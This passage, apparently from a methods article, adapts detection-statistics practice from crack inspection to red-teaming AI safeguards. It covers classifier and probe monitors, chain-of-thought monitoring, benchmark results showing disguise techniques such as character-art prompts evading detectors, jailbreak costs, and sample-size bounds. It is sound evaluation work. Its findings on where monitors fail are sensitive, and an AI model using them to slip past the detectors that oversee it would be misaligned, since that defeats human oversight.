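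If the team reduced the same 41 scores to hits and misses, the standard error would be about 0.72 by the usual large-sample formula. Getting back to 0.40 would take roughly three times as many attempts. (The Department of Defense sets a minimum of 40 targets for score data and 60 for hit/miss data.)

The tangent is a good approximation only if the formula for d90 is nearly straight over the plausible range of the parameters. The formula divides by $b_1$, so the approximation gets worse as the slope's standard error grows relative to the slope. In the hit/miss example, the standard error was 23% of the slope, which made the symmetric Wald interval misleading. Here it is 8%, so a symmetric bound is much less misleading. The problem would return for a detector whose scores barely change with difficulty.

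### Scores at the detector's limits

Detectors can only report scores within a limited range. A classifier may report 1.000 for every very obvious attack because its software rounds to three decimals, and an instrument cannot display a signal above the top of its screen. Statisticians call such scores censored, meaning that the analyst knows the true value is at or beyond the limit but not how far beyond.

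Treating these scores as exact flattens the line at the easy end, and dropping them removes the highest scores, which also biases it. The remedy is to fit the line by maximum likelihood, with a different contribution for each kind of score. Writing $\mu = b_0 - b_1 d$ for the line's height, $U$ for the upper limit and $L$ for the lower, the contributions are:

| Recorded score | Contribution to the likelihood |
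|---|---|
| Exact value $y$ | $\frac{1}{\tau}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\tau}\right)$ |
| At the upper limit | $\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-U}{\tau}\right)$ |
| At the lower limit | $\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\tau}\right)$ |

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If both censoring limits equal the threshold $t$, each score is recorded only as above or below $t$, and the likelihood becomes the one for hit/miss data with a probit link. Hit/miss data are therefore score data in which every score is censored, which is why they require more attempts.

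An analyst can also censor scores on purpose. In a worked example from the Department of Defense, signals above 1,300 bend away from the straight line. The decision threshold is only 200, so cracks with such strong signals are practically certain to be detected, and the exact strength of those signals is irrelevant to detection. The analyst therefore records them only as "more than 1,300", which keeps them from tilting the line near the threshold.

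### When detections are noise

A threshold's d90 can be misleading on its own. At a threshold of −2, the invented detector has the best d90 in the table, 5.58, but it also flags half of all harmless cases. Its line reaches the average score for harmless cases at difficulty 7.5. Attacks that hard produce the same scores as harmless cases, so the detector flags half of them by chance.

Beyond 7.5, the line predicts that attacks look less suspicious than harmless text. This can happen if attackers have worked to avoid suspicion. More often, an attack that gives the detector nothing to react to will probably score like harmless text, about −2 on average, so the curve levels off at the false-positive rate.

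In a Department of Defense handbook's example with real data, signals from cracks shorter than 8.5 thousandths of an inch were unrelated to crack length, so the analysts treated them as noise. The estimated false-positive rate was 11% from eight such signals and 7% from a larger dataset of four inspections of the same parts. The handbook considers both rates too high for a useful inspection. Where a detection curve extends to cracks this short, it recommends recalculating the curve with the nearly flat slope of the noise, but says that this is probably futile and that analysts should raise the threshold.

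Counting the flags among several thousand harmless inputs avoids inferring the noise from weak signals. It also avoids using the far tail of the normal curve, where the curve is least reliable. If a few harmless texts score unusually high, the true false-positive rate at a threshold of 1 could be several times the calculated 0.6%.

### What a ROC curve leaves out

Research on AI detectors often reports a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots detection probability against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

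The Department of Defense advises against using ROC curves for crack inspection. Engineers developed these curves in the Second World War to assess how well Allied receivers identified enemy aircraft. A bomber's size was irrelevant to that task, and most aircraft approaching in formation were hostile. ROC curves don't account for the rarity of cracks or for their size. They require a single distribution of scores for all targets, but the distribution shifts with crack size.

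For the invented detector, the AUC is 0.98 for attacks of difficulty 3, 0.88 at difficulty 5 and 0.59 at difficulty 7. Testing it on equal numbers of attacks at difficulties 0 and 3 would give an AUC of 0.99, while an equal split between difficulties 5 and 7 would give 0.74. Pooling difficulties makes the AUC misleading, just as it does a single detection rate, and plotting a separate ROC curve for each band of difficulty avoids the problem. The handbook's objection about rarity is easier to address, because anyone who knows how common attacks are can combine that figure with a point on the ROC curve.

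The same limitation applies to a metric for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning that an AI system writes before it answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores this monitoring by g-mean², which comes from earlier work by Guan and colleagues. It is the detection probability multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0, the invented detector has a g-mean² of 0.87 for attacks of difficulty 3 and 0.24 for attacks of difficulty 6.

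The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses g-mean², but splits part of its results by the property the monitor is meant to detect. Its test samples 30 responses to each prompt with an intervention meant to change the model's behaviour and 30 without it. It keeps only interventions whose effect has a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, then scores the monitor on responses not used in this selection. Otherwise, the results would be biased towards effects exaggerated by chance. The same precaution applies when a red team selects its lowest-scoring attacks for closer study, because some scored low by chance and fresh attempts are needed to identify them.

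### Whether AI detector scores fit

The Department of Defense handbook lists four conditions for the regression: the relationship is linear, the scatter is constant, the observations are uncorrelated and the errors are normally distributed. If any condition fails, the software will still draw a curve, but it will be wrong. The handbook's first step is to plot the scores.

Raw probabilities from a classifier are usually unsuitable for a straight-line fit because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Converting them to log-odds spreads them out. But a transformation that evens out the scatter can also bend the line, so the analyst has to check both the scatter and the straightness afterwards. In crack inspection, analysts customarily took logarithms of both signal and crack size, but the handbook's example fits best with the logarithm of size alone.

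#### Input and output classifiers

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 such detectors from 17 developers, the broadest recent test of its kind. They included both small models trained to detect harmful text and general-purpose language models asked whether a text was harmful. For one dataset, they disguised 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests with 13 known techniques, which produced 6,406 prompts. The disguised harmless requests are especially useful because they show whether a detector reacts to the request or to the disguise.

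The table gives the percentage of prompts that five of the detectors flagged. The plain requests come from a somewhat broader set, so the comparison is approximate.

| Detector | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 89.6 | 20.3 | 85.7 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 | 0.3 | 84.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1 | 0.9 | 84.5 | 11.5 |
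| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4 | 0.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 16.9 |

Disguising attacks hardly changes Lakera Guard's detection rate and slightly raises Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But both also flag far more harmless requests when those are disguised, which suggests that they respond to the disguise itself. The worked example assumed a fixed distribution of scores for harmless requests, but these results show that the distribution can shift with the form of the input.

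Under the normal model with equal spreads, the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, in standard deviations, equals $\Phi^{-1}$ of the detection rate minus $\Phi^{-1}$ of the false-positive rate. Disguise cuts this distance from about 4.0 to 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and from 2.1 to 1.0 for Lakera Guard. The figure of 4.0 is rough because it is based on about one false positive among 300 prompts. Still, this distance is a better guide than the detection rate to how much a disguise helps an attacker.

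The results also vary greatly by technique. When Waibl and colleagues rendered requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, the median detection rate was 43.1% for the specialised detectors and 10.1% for the general-purpose models. Only two of 19 detectors caught at least half of these prompts, and both also flagged most harmless prompts in the same form.

Because the benchmark reports verdicts instead of scores, we can't tell whether the missed prompts scored just below the threshold or the same as harmless text. A lower threshold would help only in the first case. Qwen3Guard provides some evidence for plain requests because it has an intermediate label, "Controversial". Its larger version detects 82.3% of plain harmful requests if that label doesn't count as a flag and 94.9% if it does. Counting the label works like lowering the threshold, and even then the detector flagged none of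 the 300 harmless requests.

A straight line also assumes that scores fall as difficulty rises, which isn't always true. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), which reports on the benchmark's predecessor, sorted prompts by how harmful they were and by whether they were direct or disguised. Some specialised detectors caught almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly. If a detector responds mainly to signs of disguise, the simplest attack is the hardest for it to detect, so a difficulty scale based on the attacker's sophistication would give the line the wrong slope.

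#### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. The probe's output is continuous, which suits the regression, but that output may also depend on things other than difficulty.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short inputs didn't generalise to long ones, and training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results. An analyst can account for length by adding it to the regression:

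$$y = b_0 - b_1 d - b_2 \ln(\text{length}) + \varepsilon$$

Each input length then has its own d90. The red team has to test both long and short inputs to estimate $b_2$. A single d90 from short attacks would overstate how well such a probe works on long documents.

Other differences are differences of kind, with no obvious way to place them on a scale. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split a probe's scores on held-out responses by whether the model had been instructed to deceive. The scores separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely separated spontaneous deception from truthful answers. A detection curve fitted to the instructed cases would look excellent but be useless for the spontaneous ones. Pooling the two would produce two clusters of scores, which a single normal error distribution cannot describe.

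Some of that failure may be due to the labels. In one example, the answer labeled deceptive disclosed the safety problem in almost the same words as the truthful one, so it was reasonable for their scores to be within 0.01 of each other.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes on several types of deception. The best single probe for all types raised the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, and choosing the best probe for each type increased that gain to 0.108. The larger gain is an upper bound because the probes were selected using the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of it is achievable when the type is known beforehand. This is a reason for red teams to fit a separate line for each type of attack and pool the types only if their lines are similar.

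#### Ratings on a coarse scale

Language models can also rate transcripts according to written instructions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a human would need to reach the same answer). They recommend using these ratings alongside stress tests against deliberately evasive models. A monitor that rates transcripts for suspicion works in much the same way.

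If the ratings are whole numbers, many transcripts tie. Suppose a monitor rates 200 harmless transcripts from 0 to 10: 180 get a 0, 12 get a 1, five get a 2 and three get something higher. Flagging every rating of 1 or more gives a false-positive rate of 10%, flagging 2 or more gives 4%, and no threshold gives a rate in between. A normal distribution also fits poorly when nine out of ten scores are exactly zero.

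Ordered probit regression handles this by treating each rating as a range of an underlying continuous score. The probability that an attack gets a rating of at least $k$ is

$$\Pr(\text{rating} \ge k) = \Phi(c_k - b\,d),$$

with a separate constant $c_k$ for each rating and one slope $b$ for all of them. If the team flags ratings of $k$ or more, d90 is $(c_k - 1.28)/b$. This keeps the ability to compare thresholds without new attempts, at least among those the scale allows. The shared slope is an assumption, which the team can check by fitting a separate hit/miss curve at each threshold.

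## How many attempts are needed and at which difficulties

Suppose a red team wants to show that a detector catches at least 90% of attacks rated 2 for difficulty. It tries 29 different attacks with that rating, and the detector flags every one. If the true detection probability were exactly 90%, a run of 29 flags would have a probability of

$$0.9^{29} = 0.047,$$

and at any lower detection probability the run would be rarer still. Because 0.047 is below 0.05, the team can claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. It could not do so after 28 flags, since $0.9^{28}$ is 0.052.

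### Demonstrations at a single difficulty

This is the simplest test that yields a guarantee, and inspectors still use it. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a NASA version in which an inspector must find 29 out of 29 flaws of one nominal size in a set that also includes unflawed parts.

A test can also allow for misses if it is larger. With $n$ attempts and at most $c$ misses, the requirement is

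$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{\,n-k} \le 0.05.$$

One permitted miss raises the minimum to 46 attempts, and two raise it to 61. The extra attempts make the test fairer to good detectors:

| Attempts | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true detection is 95% | If 98% | If 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% | 98% |

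A detector with a true detection rate of 95% on these attacks will fail the 29-attempt test more than three times out of four, so a failure is only weak evidence that detection is below 90%. To show 99% detection, the detector must flag 299 attacks without a miss.

The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for 29 attempts but extends to 46 after one miss, a detector that catches 90% of attempts will pass 7.2% of the time, more than the promised 5%.

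The team also can't enlarge its sample by repeating attacks, because a hundred runs of one attack still count as one attack when the claim is about all attacks of that difficulty. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, a page in an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, warns that inspecting the same 29 cracks twice does not give a sample of 58, because the sample size is the number of different cracks. Repeats do help establish how a system usually responds to one particular input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled Llama 3.1 8B's response to each prompt 20 times under different settings. A single response agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses agreed with it 95% of the time.

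The design's main weakness is that it covers only the difficulty tested. If detection falls steadily as difficulty rises, the guarantee at difficulty 2 also holds for easier attacks, but not for harder ones. Two detectors that each catch 95% of attacks at difficulty 2 would have the same chance of passing, even if one catches 70% at difficulty 5 and the other under 5%.

Grouping attacks of different difficulties to reach 29 can hide poor detection of the harder ones. NASA's contractors grouped cracks in a similar way in a 1973 study, which Parker and colleagues describe. The study gave 420 fatigue cracks to between five and seven inspectors for each inspection method. It had too few cracks of any one size, so the analysts pooled neighbouring sizes until a group met the 90% target, then credited the inspector with the smallest size in the group. In one group, crack depths ranged from 0.017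 to 0.178 inches, and the easily found deep cracks made up for misses among the shallow ones. NASA reviewed the work in 2022 and found that the resulting flaw sizes, some of which were still in its standards, were too optimistic by modern methods.

The same error is easy to make with attacks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks at difficulty 3 and 99.5% of much easier ones. If all 29 test attacks are at difficulty 3, it has about a 0.2% chance of catching every one. If 20 of the 29 are the easier ones, that chance rises to 12%. A team that saw all 29 caught would then claim 90% detection at difficulty 3, where the true figure is 80%.

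### Attempts for a whole curve

A fitted curve uses each attack at its own difficulty, so attacks don't need to be pooled. The Department of Defense sets a minimum of 60 targets for hit/miss results and 40 for scores, and notes that 120 hit/miss results would give a significantly better estimate. Under AFGROW, 30 targets are enough when there are scores.

Accounts differ on where the figure of 60 came from. Annis and Gandossi wrote in 2012 that it rested on experience alone and that nobody had published a formal study to support it. According to AFGROW, it came from a mixture of judgement, experience and simulations from the 1980s. Either way, the 2012 simulations are the most useful guide to what 60 attempts can achieve.

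Simulating random tests of different sizes took Annis and Gandossi about three weeks and answered only one of their questions, and random variation threatened to hide the smaller effects. They then found a shortcut. Each target counts as both a hit and a miss, weighted by the true probability of each. A target with a detection probability of 0.8, for instance, contributes

$$0.8\ln P + 0.2\ln(1-P)$$

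to the log-likelihood, where $P$ is the fitted probability. The best fit is then the true curve itself, and the likelihood-ratio bounds around it show what to expect from a typical test of that size.

On the 0–10 difficulty scale, where the true d90 of the worked detector is 1.82, their bounds convert as follows:

| Attempts, spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Expected d90/95 |
|---|---|
| 30 | −2.52 |
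| 45 | −1.29 |
| 60 | −0.69 |
| 90 | −0.09 |
| 120 | 0.24 |
| 180 | 0.59 |
| 501 | 1.13 |
| 1,001 | 1.35 |

With 60 attempts, the recommended minimum, the expected bound is below the bottom of the scale, as it was with 61 in the earlier example. On average, then, 60 attempts can't support a claim of 90% detection for any rated attack, though a particular run may. The expected bound reaches the bottom of the scale at about 100 attempts, and even with 1,001 it is still almost half a point below the true d90.

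At the minimum of 60, the fit becomes reasonably dependable, but the bound may still not be useful. Annis and Gandossi expect fits from smaller tests to fail more often in practice than in their simulations, because the targets in real tests are rarely centred exactly on the curve's midpoint.

They also advise that going beyond 90 targets is often not worth the cost. That advice reflects the price of making metal specimens with cracks of known size, and it applies poorly to AI systems, where automated attempts can be cheap. A team that can produce 500 distinct attacks with credible difficulty ratings has good reason to use them all. Usually, a team will run out of distinct attacks and credible ratings before it runs out of money for more attempts.

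Suppose the team wants to claim 90% detection up to difficulty 1, where the worked detector catches 94%. Interpolating in the table gives about 370 attempts. A test with every attempt at difficulty 1 would need about 130 for an even chance of supporting the same claim. The difference is partly because the curve's bound is stricter than 95% in large samples. If both bounds were equally strict, fitting the curve would take about 260 attempts, twice as many as the single-difficulty test, but the team would also learn about every other difficulty.

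### Placing the attempts

The same number of attempts can produce a much better or worse bound depending on their difficulties. Annis and Gandossi moved 60 targets around the same curve, with these results after conversion (the scale has to extend below 0 and above 10 for two of the rows):

| Placement of 60 attempts | Expected d90/95 |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10 | −0.7 |
| Evenly from −2.5 to 12.5 | −0.7 |
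| Evenly from 2.5 to 7.5 | −2.6 |
| Evenly from 3.5 to 6.5 | −4.3 |
| From 0 to 10, mostly easy | −0.7 |
| From 0 to 10, mostly hard | −4.0 |
| Evenly from 5 to 15 | −4.6 |

Sixty attempts bunched between 3.5 and 6.5 give a far worse bound than 30 attempts spread over the whole scale. The bunched attempts give a good estimate of the curve's midpoint but a poor estimate of its slope, because detection probability falls only from 74% to 26% over that range. With a true slope of 0.69, the standard error of the slope is 0.32 for the bunched attempts and 0.17 for the even spread. Since d90 lies well outside the range tested, an error in the slope shifts the estimate of d90 a long way. By the large-sample formula, the 60 bunched attempts locate d90 about as precisely as 22 spread evenly.

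The problem in the last row is a particular risk for red teams, because skilled attackers look for attacks that get through and have little interest in easy ones that the detector will obviously catch. If every attack is harder than d50, the detector flags only about six of the 60, and the team learns almost nothing about where reliable detection ends. In inspection, the Department of Defense complains of the opposite habit of testing with too many large cracks, because small ones are hard to make.

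Very easy attacks can also be a waste, since everyone expects the detector to catch them. Annis and Gandossi recommend spreading targets evenly over the range where detection probability runs from about 97% down to 3%. When in doubt, they would rather make the range too wide than too narrow. The table supports this preference, since extending the range by 2.5 points at each end barely changes the bound, while trimming it by 2.5 points worsens the bound by almost two points. Attempts near the extremes are also needed to detect a curve that levels off early.

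Even spacing means even on the difficulty scale where the log-odds follow a straight line. If the analyst expects to use the logarithm of difficulty, the attempts should be evenly spaced in the logarithm.

A red team can use its results to check whether it chose the right difficulties. Parker and colleagues repeat a recommendation that about half of the targets should lie between the smallest one detected and the largest one missed, and that misses should make up 30% to 50% of the results. A red team that records 95% flags or 95% misses has made most of its attempts at the wrong difficulties.

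The choice of attack difficulties matters less when the data are scores rather than hits and misses. Even an attack that the detector is certain to flag has a score, and that score helps to estimate the line relating score to difficulty unless it is at the limit of the detector's range. In an example from AFGROW, only cracks between about 6 and 10 thousandths of an inch deep would have been informative if recorded as hits or misses, but the signals from all the cracks contributed to the fit.

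### Choosing difficulties as the results come in

All of this advice requires some idea of where the curve lies, which is what the test is meant to estimate. One solution is to use each result to set the difficulty of the next attempt.

In an up-and-down design, the team starts at a guessed difficulty and moves one step harder after each flag and one step easier after each miss. The attempts soon gather around d50, whatever the starting difficulty. This makes the design efficient for estimating d50 but poorly suited to estimating d90. On the worked curve, with one-point steps, about three quarters of the attempts are at difficulties 4, 5 and 6, which is close to the bunched placement that performed so badly.

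A modified rule concentrates the attempts around d90 instead. The team still moves one step easier after every miss, but after a flag it moves one step harder only with probability 1/9. When the detection probability is 90%, the chance of moving harder is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, the same as the chance of a miss and therefore of moving easier. Most attempts repeat the previous difficulty, so it takes a long time to correct a starting difficulty that is far too easy.

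A D-optimal design uses a provisional curve to choose the difficulties at which attempts would estimate the curve's two coefficients most precisely. It minimises the determinant of the coefficients' covariance matrix, and therefore the area of their joint confidence region. For a logistic curve, half of the attempts go where detection probability is about 82% and half where it is about 18%. On the worked curve, these are difficulties 2.8 and 7.2.

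The D-optimal design improves only slightly on an even spread. With 60 attempts, it lowers the standard error of d90 from 0.92 to 0.85, as nine more evenly spread attempts would. The gain also depends on the provisional curve. If the team's guess for d50 is two points too high, the team will test at 4.8 and 9.2, and the standard error will rise to 1.19, which an even spread would match with only 36 attempts.

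A D-optimal design also doesn't specifically minimise the error in d90. The design that minimises only that error puts every attempt at d90, which is the single-difficulty test again and requires knowing d90 in advance.

Adaptive designs have practical costs as well:

- The team must wait for each verdict before it picks the next attack, although it can work in batches.
- It needs a stock of attacks with ratings assigned beforehand, so that one of the right difficulty is always available.
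- Two difficulties are enough to fit a line but can't reveal that the true relationship is curved.
- The raw detection rate loses its meaning, because an ordinary up-and-down test produces about half flags for any detector. The likelihood for the fitted curve stays the same, but the usual confidence bounds can be less accurate in small samples.

Earlier results should affect only the difficulty of the next attack. If the attacker studies what got through and rewrites the next attack accordingly, the test becomes a campaign of connected attempts, and the original attack's difficulty rating no longer applies.

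A reasonable compromise is to spread the first 40 or so attempts evenly across the difficulties, fit a provisional curve, and put most of the rest at the easy end, around the provisional d90. The Department of Defense similarly suggests extra targets near a90, as long as the others still cover the whole curve.

### Harmless cases

The test also needs harmless inputs to measure the false-positive rate. Every specimen in NASA's 1973 study had a flaw, so nobody could estimate how often its inspectors reported cracks that weren't there.

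The Department of Defense recommends at least three unflawed sites for each flawed one, and AFGROW recommends at least two for hit/miss data. Under the stricter rule, a test with 60 attacks needs at least 180 harmless cases. If the detector flags none of 180, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 1.7%, which would still be too high for many uses.

The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 opportunities for a false positive when the required rate is below 1%, and 1,000 when it is below 0.1%. These numbers give a false positive a fair chance of appearing but are too small to demonstrate the rate. After 100 harmless cases without a flag, the 95% upper bound is still about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 such cases, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. NASA's guidance, as Parker and colleagues report it, is more lenient. It sets a false-positive rate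 of 1% at only 50% confidence and recommends at least 60 unflawed sites with no false positives, although the plain binomial calculation gives 69.

Harmless text is usually much easier to collect than attacks, so red teams have little reason to stop at these minimums. Estimating a false-positive rate to within about a fifth of its value takes around 100 false positives. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about 100,000 harmless cases. The cases should differ from one another and resemble the traffic the detector will screen.

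### Comparing two systems

Red-teamers often test whether one system is safer than another, or whether a change to the defences helped. For these comparisons, the relevant quantity is power, the probability of finding a difference of a given size if it exists.

*Mind the GAP* (2026), which tested AI agents under different safety instructions, reports an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points with about 252 runs for each model and set of instructions. The chance is lower if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a smaller change, from 50% to 45%, a team would need about 1,570 independent attempts on each system.

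Differences in percentage points are less helpful when attacks rarely succeed. A drop from 1% to 0.5% is only half a point, but it halves the number of successful attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting this drop with 80% power takes about 3,679 attempts on each system, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[0.01(0.99)+0.005(0.995)\big]}{(0.01-0.005)^2} \approx 3{,}679,$$

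where 1.645 sets the significance level and 0.842 the power. A two-sided test needs 4,670. On average, the smaller of these tests would see about 37 successes on one system and 18 on the other. With 520 attempts each, the expected counts are about five and three, and the power is only 23%.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, and its harm rates are assumed rather than measured. But the mathematics is simple, and recalculation confirms the figures used here.

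### When no attack succeeds

A red team may try hundreds of attacks and see none succeed. The observed attack success rate is then zero, but the attack success probability may not be. The largest probability $p$ that is compatible with $n$ failures in a row, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is known as the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It uses the same calculation as the 29-attempt test but counts successful attacks instead of missed ones.

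AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them succeeds, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Publishing this bound tells readers much more than reporting only that the team saw no harmful outputs.

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is weak evidence that a system has no rarer failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of producing that result. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and to 1% about 4,600. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 prompts.

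A few successes leave nearly as much uncertainty about the success rate as none do. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate is 1.2%, and its 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

These bounds depend on the attempts being nearly independent, and they are useful only if the red team was capable of finding the failures it was looking for.

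### Weighing a clean result against one failure

Kaur also asks how far a result should change someone's mind. The comparison is between two hypotheses, a higher failure rate $p$ and an acceptable rate half as large. After $n$ attempts without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n},$$

and the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by this number. After exactly one failure, the corresponding ratio is

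$$\Lambda_1 = 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because a failure is twice as likely under the higher rate. The other term represents the attempts that didn't fail, which favour the lower rate. With 520 attempts, the odds change as follows:

| Higher rate vs. lower rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% vs. 0.5% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
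| 0.5% vs. 0.25% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% vs. 0.05% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% vs. 0.005% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the higher rate |

One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 1.33 in 1,000. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence, which Kaur emphasises as a defence of benchmarks. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so with 100,000 attempts it falls to about 7 in a million.

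In a test of 520 attempts, a clean result and a single failure support opposite hypotheses only if the higher rate is below about 2.67 in 1,000. At a rate of 1%, the test should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% about three. A single failure fits the lower rate better, so it too is evidence for the safer hypothesis. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper, but the abstract simply says that a clean result outweighs a failure, which suggests that the two always support opposite hypotheses.

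We can use the same ratio to calculate how the number of attempts needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator initially considers the two rates equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. To justify release, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 attempts without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If a team can run at most 100,000 attempts and the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, the test can't shift the odds by a factor of two even with no failures. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends evidence other than clean benchmark results.

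All these comparisons concern how often a system fails. To show that a system can fail at all, the team needs only one failure that it can reproduce, no matter how many earlier attempts produced none.

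## Measuring the difficulty of an attack

Both regression methods treat the difficulty of each attack as a known number. For a crack, that number is its length, but for an attack on an AI system, somebody has to decide what to measure. A poor choice can distort the estimates. For example, moderately unreliable ratings can move the estimated d90 by two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

A useful difficulty scale has four properties:

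- The team can assign the number before it knows whether the attack worked.
- Different people who measure the same attack arrive at the same number.
- The scale ranks attacks in the same order for different defences. Without this, a d90 of 3 for one detector and 2 for another doesn't show which detector is better.
- A given defence has a similar chance of detecting any two attacks with the same number. Otherwise, an average of 50% at difficulty 5 can hide attacks that get through every time.

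Crack length has all of these properties, at least roughly. None of the usual measures for attacks does.

### Attacker effort

Engineers can describe a machine by the probability that it runs for a given time without failing. Time works badly for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, therefore replaced time with the effort an attacker spends. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security function is

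$$R(e) = \Pr(E > e),$$

the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends $e$.

Effort in this sense combines money, time, experience and ability, and the combination has no unit. Hours alone are an ambiguous measure of it. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 testers who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both teams spend 50 hours in total, but the experts produce harder attacks. In the simplest model that Littlewood and colleagues consider, the probability of surviving attackers who put in efforts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is $\exp(-\lambda\sum e_i)$, where $\lambda$ is the breach rate per unit of effort, so the probability depends only on total effort. They call this model very naive. For example, extra attackers add little if they all draw on the same small stock of ideas.

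The difficulty of an attack can be measured in dollars, but the price of an attack changes quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and $168. The difficulty of the same network, measured in dollars, therefore fell by about 60% with one new model.

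Finding an attack can also take more effort than reusing it. Littlewood and colleagues note that, after the first breach, some vulnerabilities allow many more with little effort. An attack that took one person seven hours to develop may take the next person a minute to repeat, although it is just as hard to detect.

### Budgets and breaking times

A red team can use effort as a covariate (an explanatory variable in the regression) if it fixes the effort in advance. The time it took to break a system is a result of the test, so it belongs in the regression as an outcome variable.

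Published figures are often breaking times, usually for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one model, and over seven hours on the other. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, so that figure excludes the time spent inventing it.

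Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, he gives about five hours for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported a time of about six hours for getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These numbers are useful for comparing defences, but they don't measure the difficulty of individual attacks.

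Using breaking time as the difficulty scale would produce a meaningless curve of attack success against difficulty. Every attack with a recorded breaking time succeeded, so the success rate would be 100% at every difficulty, and systems that nobody broke would have no difficulty value. Breaking times need methods that treat them as outcomes, such as survival analysis.

According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI set its budget beforehand and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for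 GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so it could give only a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost for those two. The numbers of attacks are covariates, and the costs are outcomes.

### Attack families

The FAR.AI counts also show why a number of tries means little unless the tries are of the same kind:

| Attacks tried | Universal jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
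| 1,000 random | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | none |
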